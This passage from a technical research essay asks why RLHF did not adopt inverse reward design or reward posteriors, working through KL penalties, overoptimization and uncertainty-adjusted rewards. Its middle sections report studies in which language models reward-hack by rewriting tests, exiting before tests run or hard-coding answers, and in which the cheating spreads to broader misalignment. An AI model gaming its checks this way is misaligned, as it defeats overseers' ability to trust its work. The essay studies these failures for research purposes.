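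The instructions to labelers are a better candidate for the designer's reward, because somebody wrote them. For the one-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to look first at how far its central joint moved to the right, and to use the joint's height to break ties. This is close to a reward function in words. Contractors for the Atari games also had to play each game for five minutes before judging any clips.

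But applying IRD to these instructions would be much harder than applying it to a reward function. The likelihood depends on the behavior that each alternative set of instructions would have produced. To find that out, a developer would have to give people the alternative instructions, collect new comparisons, train a new reward model and train a new agent. The comparisons can also contain information that the instructions lack. The Enduro instructions told contractors to favor passing other cars, and the contractors worked out for themselves that catching up was also useful.

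Even so, there is a case for treating instructions as evidence. If they contain a mistake, careful labelers will repeat it in every comparison, and more comparisons will make the reward model more confident in it. Only a method that models why somebody wrote those instructions has a chance of detecting the mistake.

### Comparisons have a likelihood of their own

The main objection to this explanation is that a developer doesn't need a written reward to compute a reward posterior. The Bradley-Terry formula already provides a likelihood for comparisons.

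Bayes' rule can be applied to labelers' choices without a designer's reward function. Suppose clip A is either one point better or one point worse than clip B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. A labeler picks A with probability 0.73 if it is better and 0.27 if it is worse. If one labeler picks A, the posterior probability that A is better rises to 0.73. If three labelers independently pick A, it rises to 0.95, or to 0.93 if labelers choose at random 10% of the time.

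Comparisons also avoid the long normalizing sum that makes IRD hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves listed answers to comparison questions, along with demonstrations and control signals, as human behavior that provides evidence about a reward function.

Christiano and colleagues knew about the Bayesian alternative. They wrote that their way of collecting feedback closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, which had used Bayesian inference to fit a reward function to comparisons. That paper used hand-coded features and simulated answers, and Christiano and colleagues doubted that its methods would work on complex tasks or with real people. Even this Bayesian method used a point estimate, the peak of its posterior, to choose behavior. Christiano and colleagues also described their own method as a special case of the assistance game in which the person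 can only state preferences.

The lack of a written reward therefore explains why RLHF didn't include IRD, but not why it didn't include a distribution over rewards. The doubts Christiano and colleagues expressed in 2017 were about scale.

A posterior from comparisons would still depend on having the right model of how people choose. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a problem with the standard formula, which adds up the rewards within a clip. People tend to prefer a clip that ends closer to the goal, even if nothing in it has earned any reward yet, so the formula treats getting closer as valuable in itself. This helped in the Atari game Enduro. But in Van Roy's example from Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent that had learned its reward from comparisons got stuck at the top of the ladder.

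A small error of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose an agent earns 20 points for reaching a goal and then needs about 100 steps to get back to the last stop before it. The agent loses 1 point for each step it spends at that stop, so repeating the loop earns about 0.19 points per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives 1 point for each step at the stop, staying there appears to earn 1 point per step, and continuing to the goal only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and loses 1 point per step under the true reward.

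Van Roy suggests scoring a clip by its rewards plus the value of the situation in which it ends, and learning both from the comparisons. A Bayesian method that used the standard formula would not solve the problem, because more comparisons would lead it to assign a higher probability to the wrong reward.

### Written rewards return

Developers later went back to writing rewards, so the explanation can also be tested. If the lack of a written reward was the main obstacle to IRD, IRD should have become more attractive at that point.

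Four kinds of written reward are now in use or under study. Suppose a user asks a language model for a Python function that sorts a list.

- **Rule-based rewards.** A program adds or subtracts fixed amounts when it finds certain features. For example, the response might gain 0.1 points for putting the code in the requested format.
- **Verifiable rewards.** A program might run the function on several lists and give 1 point if every list comes back in order, and 0 otherwise.
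- **Grading rubrics.** A language model does the judging. If correctness counts for 0.5, handling of empty lists for 0.3 and clear comments for 0.2, a correct function without comments that handles empty lists scores 0.8.
- **Constitutions.** People write general principles, such as being honest and avoiding harm, and a language model judges how well a response follows them. Its judgments do the work that labelers' judgments do in ordinary RLHF.

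In all four cases, people chose the rules, tests or principles with certain situations in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) accordingly uses one mathematical model for rewards that count passed unit tests, rewards learned from human feedback and rewards derived from a constitution. Each is a proxy for a true reward that the system isn't given.

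### Models that exploit their tests

A model can hack a verifiable reward even though the test returns the same result every time, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Countdown-Code*. Their puzzles ask a model to combine numbers into a target, for example to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test reports success. The true reward, which the researchers measured but did not use in training, is 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses each original number exactly once.

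The researchers first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, were cheats that passed. The models then trained by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new puzzles.

After this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most probable output, almost always by rewriting the test. It had not learned to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning. It also cheated more on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly ever cheated on the puzzles, even after the same training.

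In the other case, described in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the larger Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. By the end of training, it cheated almost 100% of the time. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one in which an AI trading assistant could frame a colleague for breaking securities law. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general misbehavior emergent misalignment.

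Both experiments made cheating easy, and Jose and Stastny's prompts included hints about the available tricks. But Khalifa and colleagues cite 2025 reports of the same kind of test tampering in commercial training.

### What IRD would infer from a test

The puzzle experiment has a written proxy, the test, so IRD could in principle apply to it. Suppose the designer wants either a real solution or a passing test by any means, with a prior of 0.5 for each. The designer pictured a model that could edit only the solution file. Such a model would behave the same way under either goal, so the designer would have been equally likely to write this test in both cases, and the posterior stays at 0.5 for each.

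In the real environment, the model can also edit the test. The literal reward for doing so is always 1. Its true value is 1 if the designer only wants the test to pass and 0 if the designer wants a solution, which averages 0.5 under the posterior. An honest attempt with a 78% chance of success is worth 0.78 under both goals, so it is better. On a puzzle with a 30% chance of success, a model that maximizes the average would edit the test, while one that plans for the worst case would still try to solve the puzzle.

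No published case is known of an AI company applying inverse reward design (IRD), or similar inference, to a written reward to train a language model. This is only weak evidence that none has tried, because companies keep much of their training private and may do similar work under another name. But if companies do not use IRD even now, the lack of a written reward can't be the whole reason.

In practice, someone also has to supply the list of possible true goals, which is easy for an arithmetic puzzle but hard for a request for advice. The direct way to find out how a language model would behave under each alternative reward is to train it again with that reward.

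Developers can also often fix a loophole once they have found it, without inferring anything about the designer. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for passing by cheating, which requires only a program that detects changes to the test file or the puzzle. With larger penalties, cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Removing the cheating examples before training worked even better on the puzzles. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried.

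Marklund and colleagues agree that developers can usually patch a particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much a fixed reward function must reveal about the true reward if a very capable agent is to maximize it safely:

bits needed ≥ D / a

Here *a* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures the gap between the lowest acceptable true reward and the true reward from optimizing an unrelated goal. If these rewards are 0.5 and 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the designer has to communicate at least 2.3 billion bits, and a comparison between two options provides at most one bit.

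The bound also applies to IRD when a system infers a posterior from a written reward and then maximizes the posterior mean, because that mean is itself a fixed reward function. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities or letting it keep learning about people's preferences, for example by asking questions. However, their basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but human preferences probably have much more structure, and that structure would reduce the number of bits needed.

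Some recent research uses related tools. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models, and cites the IRD paper. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to separate a reward into a clean part and a part that encourages hacking. A developer can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or cap it. These methods are closer to inspecting what a model has learned than to interpreting what its designer meant.

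### Telling the model that its reward is flawed

A simpler method has had more influence on industry. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the flawed training signal and changes the instructions to match it. If the training examples contain code that cheats on a test, the developer adds a sentence to each prompt asking for code that works only on that test. The model then learns to cheat when asked, and is less likely to cheat when the developer removes the sentence after training.

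Like IRD, inoculation prompting treats a reward as something to interpret in light of the setting that produced it. In IRD, the system works out where the written reward might be wrong, whereas inoculation prompting requires the developer to know the flaw already and describe it, and the system doesn't keep a distribution over possible goals. Wichers and colleagues list this need for advance knowledge as a limitation.

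They tested the method on cheating in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, excessive agreement with users, and rude replies on Reddit. In the main coding test, every training example contained cheating, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model still wrote correct solutions more often than before training. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the test of excessive agreement, asking the model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked much better than asking it to "respond" as if it was.

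In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) measured a further weakness, that a user can bring the behavior back by typing the training prompt. They trained three models on programming examples that cheat by hard-coding the expected answers. They also trained the inoculated versions on clean examples without the prompt. The table shows how often each model hard-coded answers to new problems.

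| | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without inoculation | 96.3% | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| Trained with inoculation | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Trained with inoculation, user types the training prompt or a close variant | 75.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Original model, user types the training prompt | 31.5% | 96.9% | 40.1% |

Inoculation almost eliminated hard-coding under ordinary prompts. With the training prompt, Qwen and OLMo hard-coded answers about twice as often as the original models. Gemma's figure is weak evidence about inoculation because the original model already followed the request almost every time.

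Africa and Holmes then replaced the English sentence with a new token that users cannot type, and removed the token before deployment. With the English prompt, hard-coding fell to 29.7% for Qwen and 10.4% for OLMo, but was still 73.7% for Gemma. They concluded that their method hides the behavior without deleting it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common safety interventions can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it.

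These tests trained models to imitate examples. The evidence from reinforcement learning, where models discover exploits, is less consistent. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models still cheated on the programming problems, but their misalignment scores elsewhere were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also mention a replication on different models that found no measurable benefit. In the puzzle experiment, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated cheating after training but slowed the learning of real solutions, which recovered only partly.

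According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Jose and Stastny note that Claude's constitution explicitly includes inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the right understanding of its rewards once, before training, which would be more convenient than adding a sentence to every prompt. They used about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs about its reward therefore poorly predict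 what it will learn from that reward.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes somewhat closer to IRD. Its method labels training data with the kind of evaluation behind the feedback, so a model can learn how weak feedback relates to the behavior a stronger evaluation would favor. The developer can then treat weak feedback as partial evidence about the goal instead of dismissing it as a request for bad behavior. So far the method has had only two small proof-of-concept experiments.

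## The KL penalty and fresh labels as substitutes for uncertainty, from 2019

RLHF had no hand-written reward from which to infer the intended one, but developers could still have computed a reward posterior from labelers' comparisons. Perhaps they saw little need for one because the KL penalty and new labels on the current model's outputs were simpler ways to protect against a wrong reward model. Whether these can replace a posterior depends on what an accurate posterior would have changed.

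### What a posterior would change

A system that only maximizes expected reward can replace its posterior over reward functions with the posterior's mean. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general proof. The result still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty depends only on the output probabilities of the trained model and the model it started from, so it is the same for every candidate reward function.

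The posterior's mean can still differ from the score that a best-fitting reward model gives. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, then:

expected true reward = score × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

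Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A response that resembles many labeled examples has a score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.25, so its expected true reward is 1.6. A response unlike anything in the data has a score of 3 and a noise variance of 4, so its expected true reward is only 0.6. Even a risk-neutral system should therefore choose the response that scored 2. If the noise variance were the same for every response, all scores would shrink by the same factor and their ranking would not change.

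An accurate posterior would thus correct some scores, but a single reward model could store the corrected scores. Beyond that, the width of the posterior matters only if the system is cautious, can ask questions or will learn more later. For example, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a posterior to train a learner that can be risk-averse, and to choose where an expert should give the next demonstrations. The basic reinforcement learning step of RLHF meets none of these conditions, because the trainer maximizes an average, the model cannot ask anyone what they want, and no labels arrive until the step is over.

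### A charge for leaving familiar text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers chose the best of four outputs, and the reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula, extended from two options to four.

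The trainer then maximized this quantity:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, ρ)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and ρ is the original model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in inverse reward design. KL(π, ρ) is the average of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over the responses π produces. If π becomes ten times as likely as ρ to give some response, the penalty for that response is 2.3β points.

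Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps outputs varied, and it keeps the language model within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers removed the penalty in a test that used a sentiment classifier as the reward, the language model produced gibberish such as "easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

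Of the KL penalty's purposes, the one related to uncertainty is keeping outputs within the range where the reward model is valid. The first labels are all for outputs of the original model, so there are many labeled examples near text that this model often produces and few near text that it almost never produces. The original model's probabilities are therefore a rough measure of how reliable the reward model's scores are. The developer already has the original model, so this measure requires no additional model.

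The objective has an exact optimum:

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimal model's probability for each response is the original probability times a factor that grows with the score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the reward model greatly overrates two of them, a fluent but false answer and a line of gibberish. The last three columns show how often the optimal model would give each response.

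| Response | Original probability | Score | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 89% | 0 | 65% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Better answer | 10% | 1 | 20% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fluent, false answer | 1% | 3 | 15% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Gibberish | 10⁻²⁰ | 8 | 0% | 0% | 99.98% |

A moderate penalty stops the gibberish despite its very high score, but it does not stop the false answer, because the original model already gave that answer 1% of the time. Only a strong penalty limits the false answer, but it also prevents most of the improvement that training was meant to produce. A posterior could in principle lower the false answer's score where the reward model has little evidence, without lowering the better answer's score.

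A bug at OpenAI showed how little the KL penalty depends on whether the reward is right. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model optimized for negative sentiment while still writing natural language. OpenAI had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

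### Labels on the current model's outputs

As training changes the language model, the reward model has to score outputs less and less like the ones it learned from. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept sending outputs of the current language model to labelers during training. They fitted the reward model before reinforcement learning began and refitted it 19 times as labels came in, each time using all the labels collected so far.

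Fresh labels made no clear difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the model trained with fresh labels 50% of the time for cheerful text and 52% for descriptive text. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, they preferred it 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts. These comparisons are noisy because each model comes from a single training run. People preferred the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

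Fresh labels can partly substitute for a posterior. Active IRD uses a posterior to predict which questions would be most informative. In RLHF, reinforcement learning finds many of the reward model's mistakes because it pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. Labelers who judge the current outputs will see those responses, and the next reward model can learn from their judgments. But labelers can correct a mistake only after the language model starts making it, and many of their labels go to responses that the reward model already scored correctly.

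New labels also repeat any mistake that the labelers make consistently. The summarization models trained only with human feedback learned to copy sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. A reward posterior would have had the same problem unless its model of labelers allowed for such shortcuts.

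The researchers found continuous labeling hard to run and planned to collect labels in batches instead.

### Bayesian inference over outputs

There is a sense in which RLHF with a KL penalty is already Bayesian. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for the optimal model as Bayes' rule. The original language model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal trained model is the posterior. Reinforcement learning then approximates this posterior, because the objective can be rewritten as:

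average of r − β × KL(π, ρ) = constant − β × KL(π, π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Maximizing the objective therefore means bringing the model being trained as close as possible to π*.

This reading explains why RLHF would need the penalty even if the reward model were perfect. Without the penalty, the optimal model gives the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that people would not want a language model to produce only one text, even the best one.

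However, Korbak and colleagues' posterior is a distribution over outputs, while CHAI's proposal concerns a distribution over rewards. One can be wide while the other is narrow. A developer may know exactly what makes a birthday message good, but the distribution over outputs should still be wide because many messages are good. If someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine, the trained model may give nearly the same answer every time, even though the reward is uncertain because the reward model has seen no labels on the subject. Korbak and colleagues took the reward model as given and listed its errors among the limitations their account does not cover.

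### A reward adjusted for uncertainty

Pessimism means lowering the reward of a response where the reward estimate is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived how large the reduction should be for a developer who has a probability distribution over the reward of each response. They imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution but has to pay for the change. The derivation has four steps:

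1. Let p(r) be the developer's distribution over the reward of one response.
2. The adversary picks another distribution, Q, to make the average reward as low as possible, and pays β × KL(Q, p) for departing from p. The adjusted reward is the minimum over all Q of (average of r under Q) + β × KL(Q, p).
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives the adversary's best choice, Q*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / C, where C is the average of exp(−r/β) under p. This choice moves probability toward low rewards.
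4. From step 3, log(Q*/p) is −r/β − log C, so the adversary's payment is −(average of r under Q*) − β log C. Adding the average reward cancels everything except −β log C.

The result is:

adjusted reward = −β × log( average of exp(−r/β) )

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this simplifies to μ − σ²/(2β). Other distributions add terms for skewness and the shape of the tails.

The formula covers three rules researchers already used to combine the scores of an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. It approaches the average score as β becomes very large, because the adversary can then make almost no change, and the minimum score as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it exactly equals the third rule, the average minus a multiple of the variance, with a multiple of 1/(2β).

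Suppose three reward models score a response at 2, 2 and −1. The average is 1, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 2.

| β | Full formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.89 | −9.00 |

The full formula moves from near the average to near the minimum. The variance rule matches it at first but then falls to −9, far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, which contain too little information to estimate the further terms.

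The adjustment can change which response ranks higher. Suppose response A has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. With β = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 1.0 − 0.04 = 0.96 for A and 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.50 for B, so A ranks higher. With β = 5, they are 0.996 and 1.40, so B ranks higher. The ranking changes at β = 0.96.

The same β also sets how strongly training responds to the scores. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give A or B. With β = 0.5, the optimal trained model would choose B 73% of the time using the means and 29% using the adjusted rewards. With β = 5, it would choose B about 52% of the time in both cases. Using a posterior therefore changes the trained model very little when the KL penalty is strong. This depends partly on Hahami and colleagues' decision, made for simplicity, to use one number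 for both the KL penalty and the adversary's payment. A developer could set them separately and combine a strong KL penalty with strong pessimism.

Bayes' rule alone does not lead to this caution. If a developer extends the reading by Korbak and colleagues to an uncertain reward, averaging the evidence exp(r/β) over the possible rewards, uncertainty raises the adjusted reward instead of lowering it. For a normal distribution, the adjusted reward becomes μ + σ²/(2β), which with β = 0.5 is 1.04 for A and 2.50 for B. The average of an exponential depends mostly on its largest values, so a response gains more from possibly being excellent than it loses from possibly being bad. B would score 1.5 under expected reward and 0.5 under the pessimistic rule. A developer has to choose among these rules on other grounds, as with the unfamiliar lava. The case for pessimism in RLHF is that training favors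 overrated responses, so the errors that matter are mostly overestimates.

All of this assumes the developer has a distribution whose width reflects real ignorance. Hahami and colleagues state this requirement and report no experiments of their own.

### Point estimates learn quickly under a KL penalty

Theorists have also found a reason to leave the posterior out. In most reinforcement learning problems, a learner that trusts its current best estimate can underrate a good action early on, stop trying it, and never discover the mistake. Provably efficient methods usually avoid this with optimism, which adds a bonus to uncertain actions so that the learner tries them. Both optimism and pessimism, which these methods use when learning from a fixed dataset, require a measure of uncertainty.

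*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a learner with a KL penalty doesn't need to raise or lower its reward estimates to account for uncertainty. The method fits the most probable reward function to all the comparisons so far and computes the model that would be optimal if that function were correct. It then collects another comparison, between a response from the current model and one from the original model, and repeats.

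They measured performance by regret, the total shortfall from the best possible value of the objective. After T comparisons, regret grows in proportion to log T, whereas the standard lower bound without a KL penalty grows with the square root of T. For T = 10,000, these are about 9 and 100, ignoring constants. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred times.

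The penalty has this effect because it prevents the model from dropping any response entirely. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal model for any reward function gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as the original model did. An underrated response therefore keeps appearing, labelers keep judging it, and the new labels correct the reward estimate.

The proof also assumes that the learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, though the researchers note that standard methods extend the proof to infinite sets. If the dataset is fixed, the labeled responses must cover what the original model produces. These are close to the conditions under which a Bayesian posterior would be reliable, so the theorem suggests that a posterior does little to speed up learning where it would work best. The theorem does not apply where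 the reward model cannot represent what people want.

The strength of the penalty also matters, because the guarantee is practically useful only when the penalty is strong. With a fixed dataset, the bound on the number of comparisons contains the factor (6/β) × e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 for β = 1 and about 79 billion for β = 0.1, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. The comparison is rough because their rewards were on a different scale, and real learners may do far better than a worst-case bound. In simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that the simple method did almost as well as optimism, with slightly higher regret.

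Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, went further by counting only whether the learner ranks the best response first. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues, both for RLHF with fresh labels and for the equivalent form of DPO. The remaining regret in the logarithmic result comes from the randomness that the KL penalty keeps in the model's outputs. Kang assumes that the best response always beats the next best by some minimum margin, which is doubtful for open-ended requests with many equally good answers.

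### Measuring overoptimization

These theorems describe how quickly a learner approaches the right answer when its assumptions hold. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model trains for too long against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called it the gold model. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons that the gold model had labeled. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

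The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b log d)

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b d)

Best-of-n means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score under reinforcement learning would peak at 1.36 at a KL divergence of about 7, then return to its starting value at about 55. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

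One of Gao and colleagues' test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the correct answer's. The gold model has errors too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the gap between the gold model and what people want.

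Larger reward models and more data both reduced overoptimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores would only slow the improvement, because a higher score would still mean a higher expected reward. The decline therefore points to the kind of error that epistemic uncertainty is supposed to detect.

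The experiments also tested the KL penalty. A stronger penalty kept the model closer to the original, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect as ending training early. The researchers caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits the total damage but does not make training favor good changes over bad ones. An accurate estimate of uncertainty ought to produce a higher gold score at the same distance, which is roughly what later experiments with ensembles tested.

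*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold model. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

Fresh labels look better on this evidence. If a developer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds, and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of:

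b × d × log k

In the example above, at a KL divergence of about 7, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.36 to about 3.2. Each doubling of k increases the gain, but Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three, and overoptimization never disappeared.

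### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The proof depends on how often the original model produces responses with extreme scores. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of a score falls at least exponentially as the score becomes more extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so very high scores are not rare enough for the penalty to prevent this failure.

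If a model gives responses scoring above some threshold t with probability 5/t, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original model, its average score rises by at least about 5 points. The table shows the KL divergence for two original distributions, one in which the probability of a score above t is 1/t³ and one in which it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Heavy tail (1/t³) | Light tail (e^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|
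| 1,000 | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

With a light tail, the model has to move a long way from the original to gain 5 points, but with a heavy tail it can gain them for almost no KL divergence. It does this by very occasionally giving a response with an enormous score, while keeping almost all its other responses the same. If the enormous scores are errors of the reward model, and the true value of responses has a light tail, the trained model is no better than the original. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the KL divergence is already close to zero.

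Kwa and colleagues proved that the opposite happens if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. As the developer relaxes the penalty, the true value of the optimal model's responses rises without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 30,000 random strings and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger reward model overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. This supports the penalty, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. The theorem shows only that bad models with high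 scores exist, and they think ordinary training is more likely to move far from the original model than to find one of them. Limiting rewards to a fixed range rules out the failure, and the proof by Wu and colleagues assumes such a range.

Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on a response's true value. In one of their examples, the reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad responses, but makes large random errors on responses whose true value is between −1 and 1. These errors average zero for each response, but nearly all the highest scores still go to mediocre responses that the model overrated by chance, because outstanding responses are much rarer than large errors.

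A posterior could help in this case by showing where the reward model is unreliable, which is where the errors are concentrated. The developer would then have reason to be suspicious of a very high score. The KL penalty treats a mediocre response and an outstanding one alike if the original model was equally likely to give either.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a different remedy, replacing the KL divergence with the related Rényi divergence. Open reward models again looked roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the researchers had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially to test the remedy. For now, heavy tails seem more like a possible danger for future reward models than an explanation of present failures.

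### Training without the penalty

By 2025, some developers had stopped using the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples. Hu and colleagues improved a model's reasoning at scale with rule-based rewards and no penalty. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty when training models to produce long chains of reasoning, arguing that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better. The 2026 paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. It proposes improving the reward signal instead.

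Developers removed the KL penalty mainly where a program checks the answer. Those cases have no reward model whose uncertainty developers could estimate, so removing the penalty didn't make a posterior more attractive, even if the penalty was what had made one unnecessary. These rewards usually have a fixed range, which also rules out the heavy-tail failure. A model can still cheat on the check, and without the penalty nothing in the objective discourages it from learning a cheat that the original model would almost never have tried.

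## Attempts to give language reward models a posterior, from 2017

The KL penalty and fresh labels were simpler than a reward posterior, but some researchers still tried to compute one. Exact Bayesian inference over billions of parameters is impossible in practice, so they all used approximations. Perhaps companies didn't adopt these approximations because they required too much compute, or because they were too inaccurate to justify it. If compute was the main obstacle, posteriors should have spread once methods that needed little of it became available.

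### Three reward predictors in 2017

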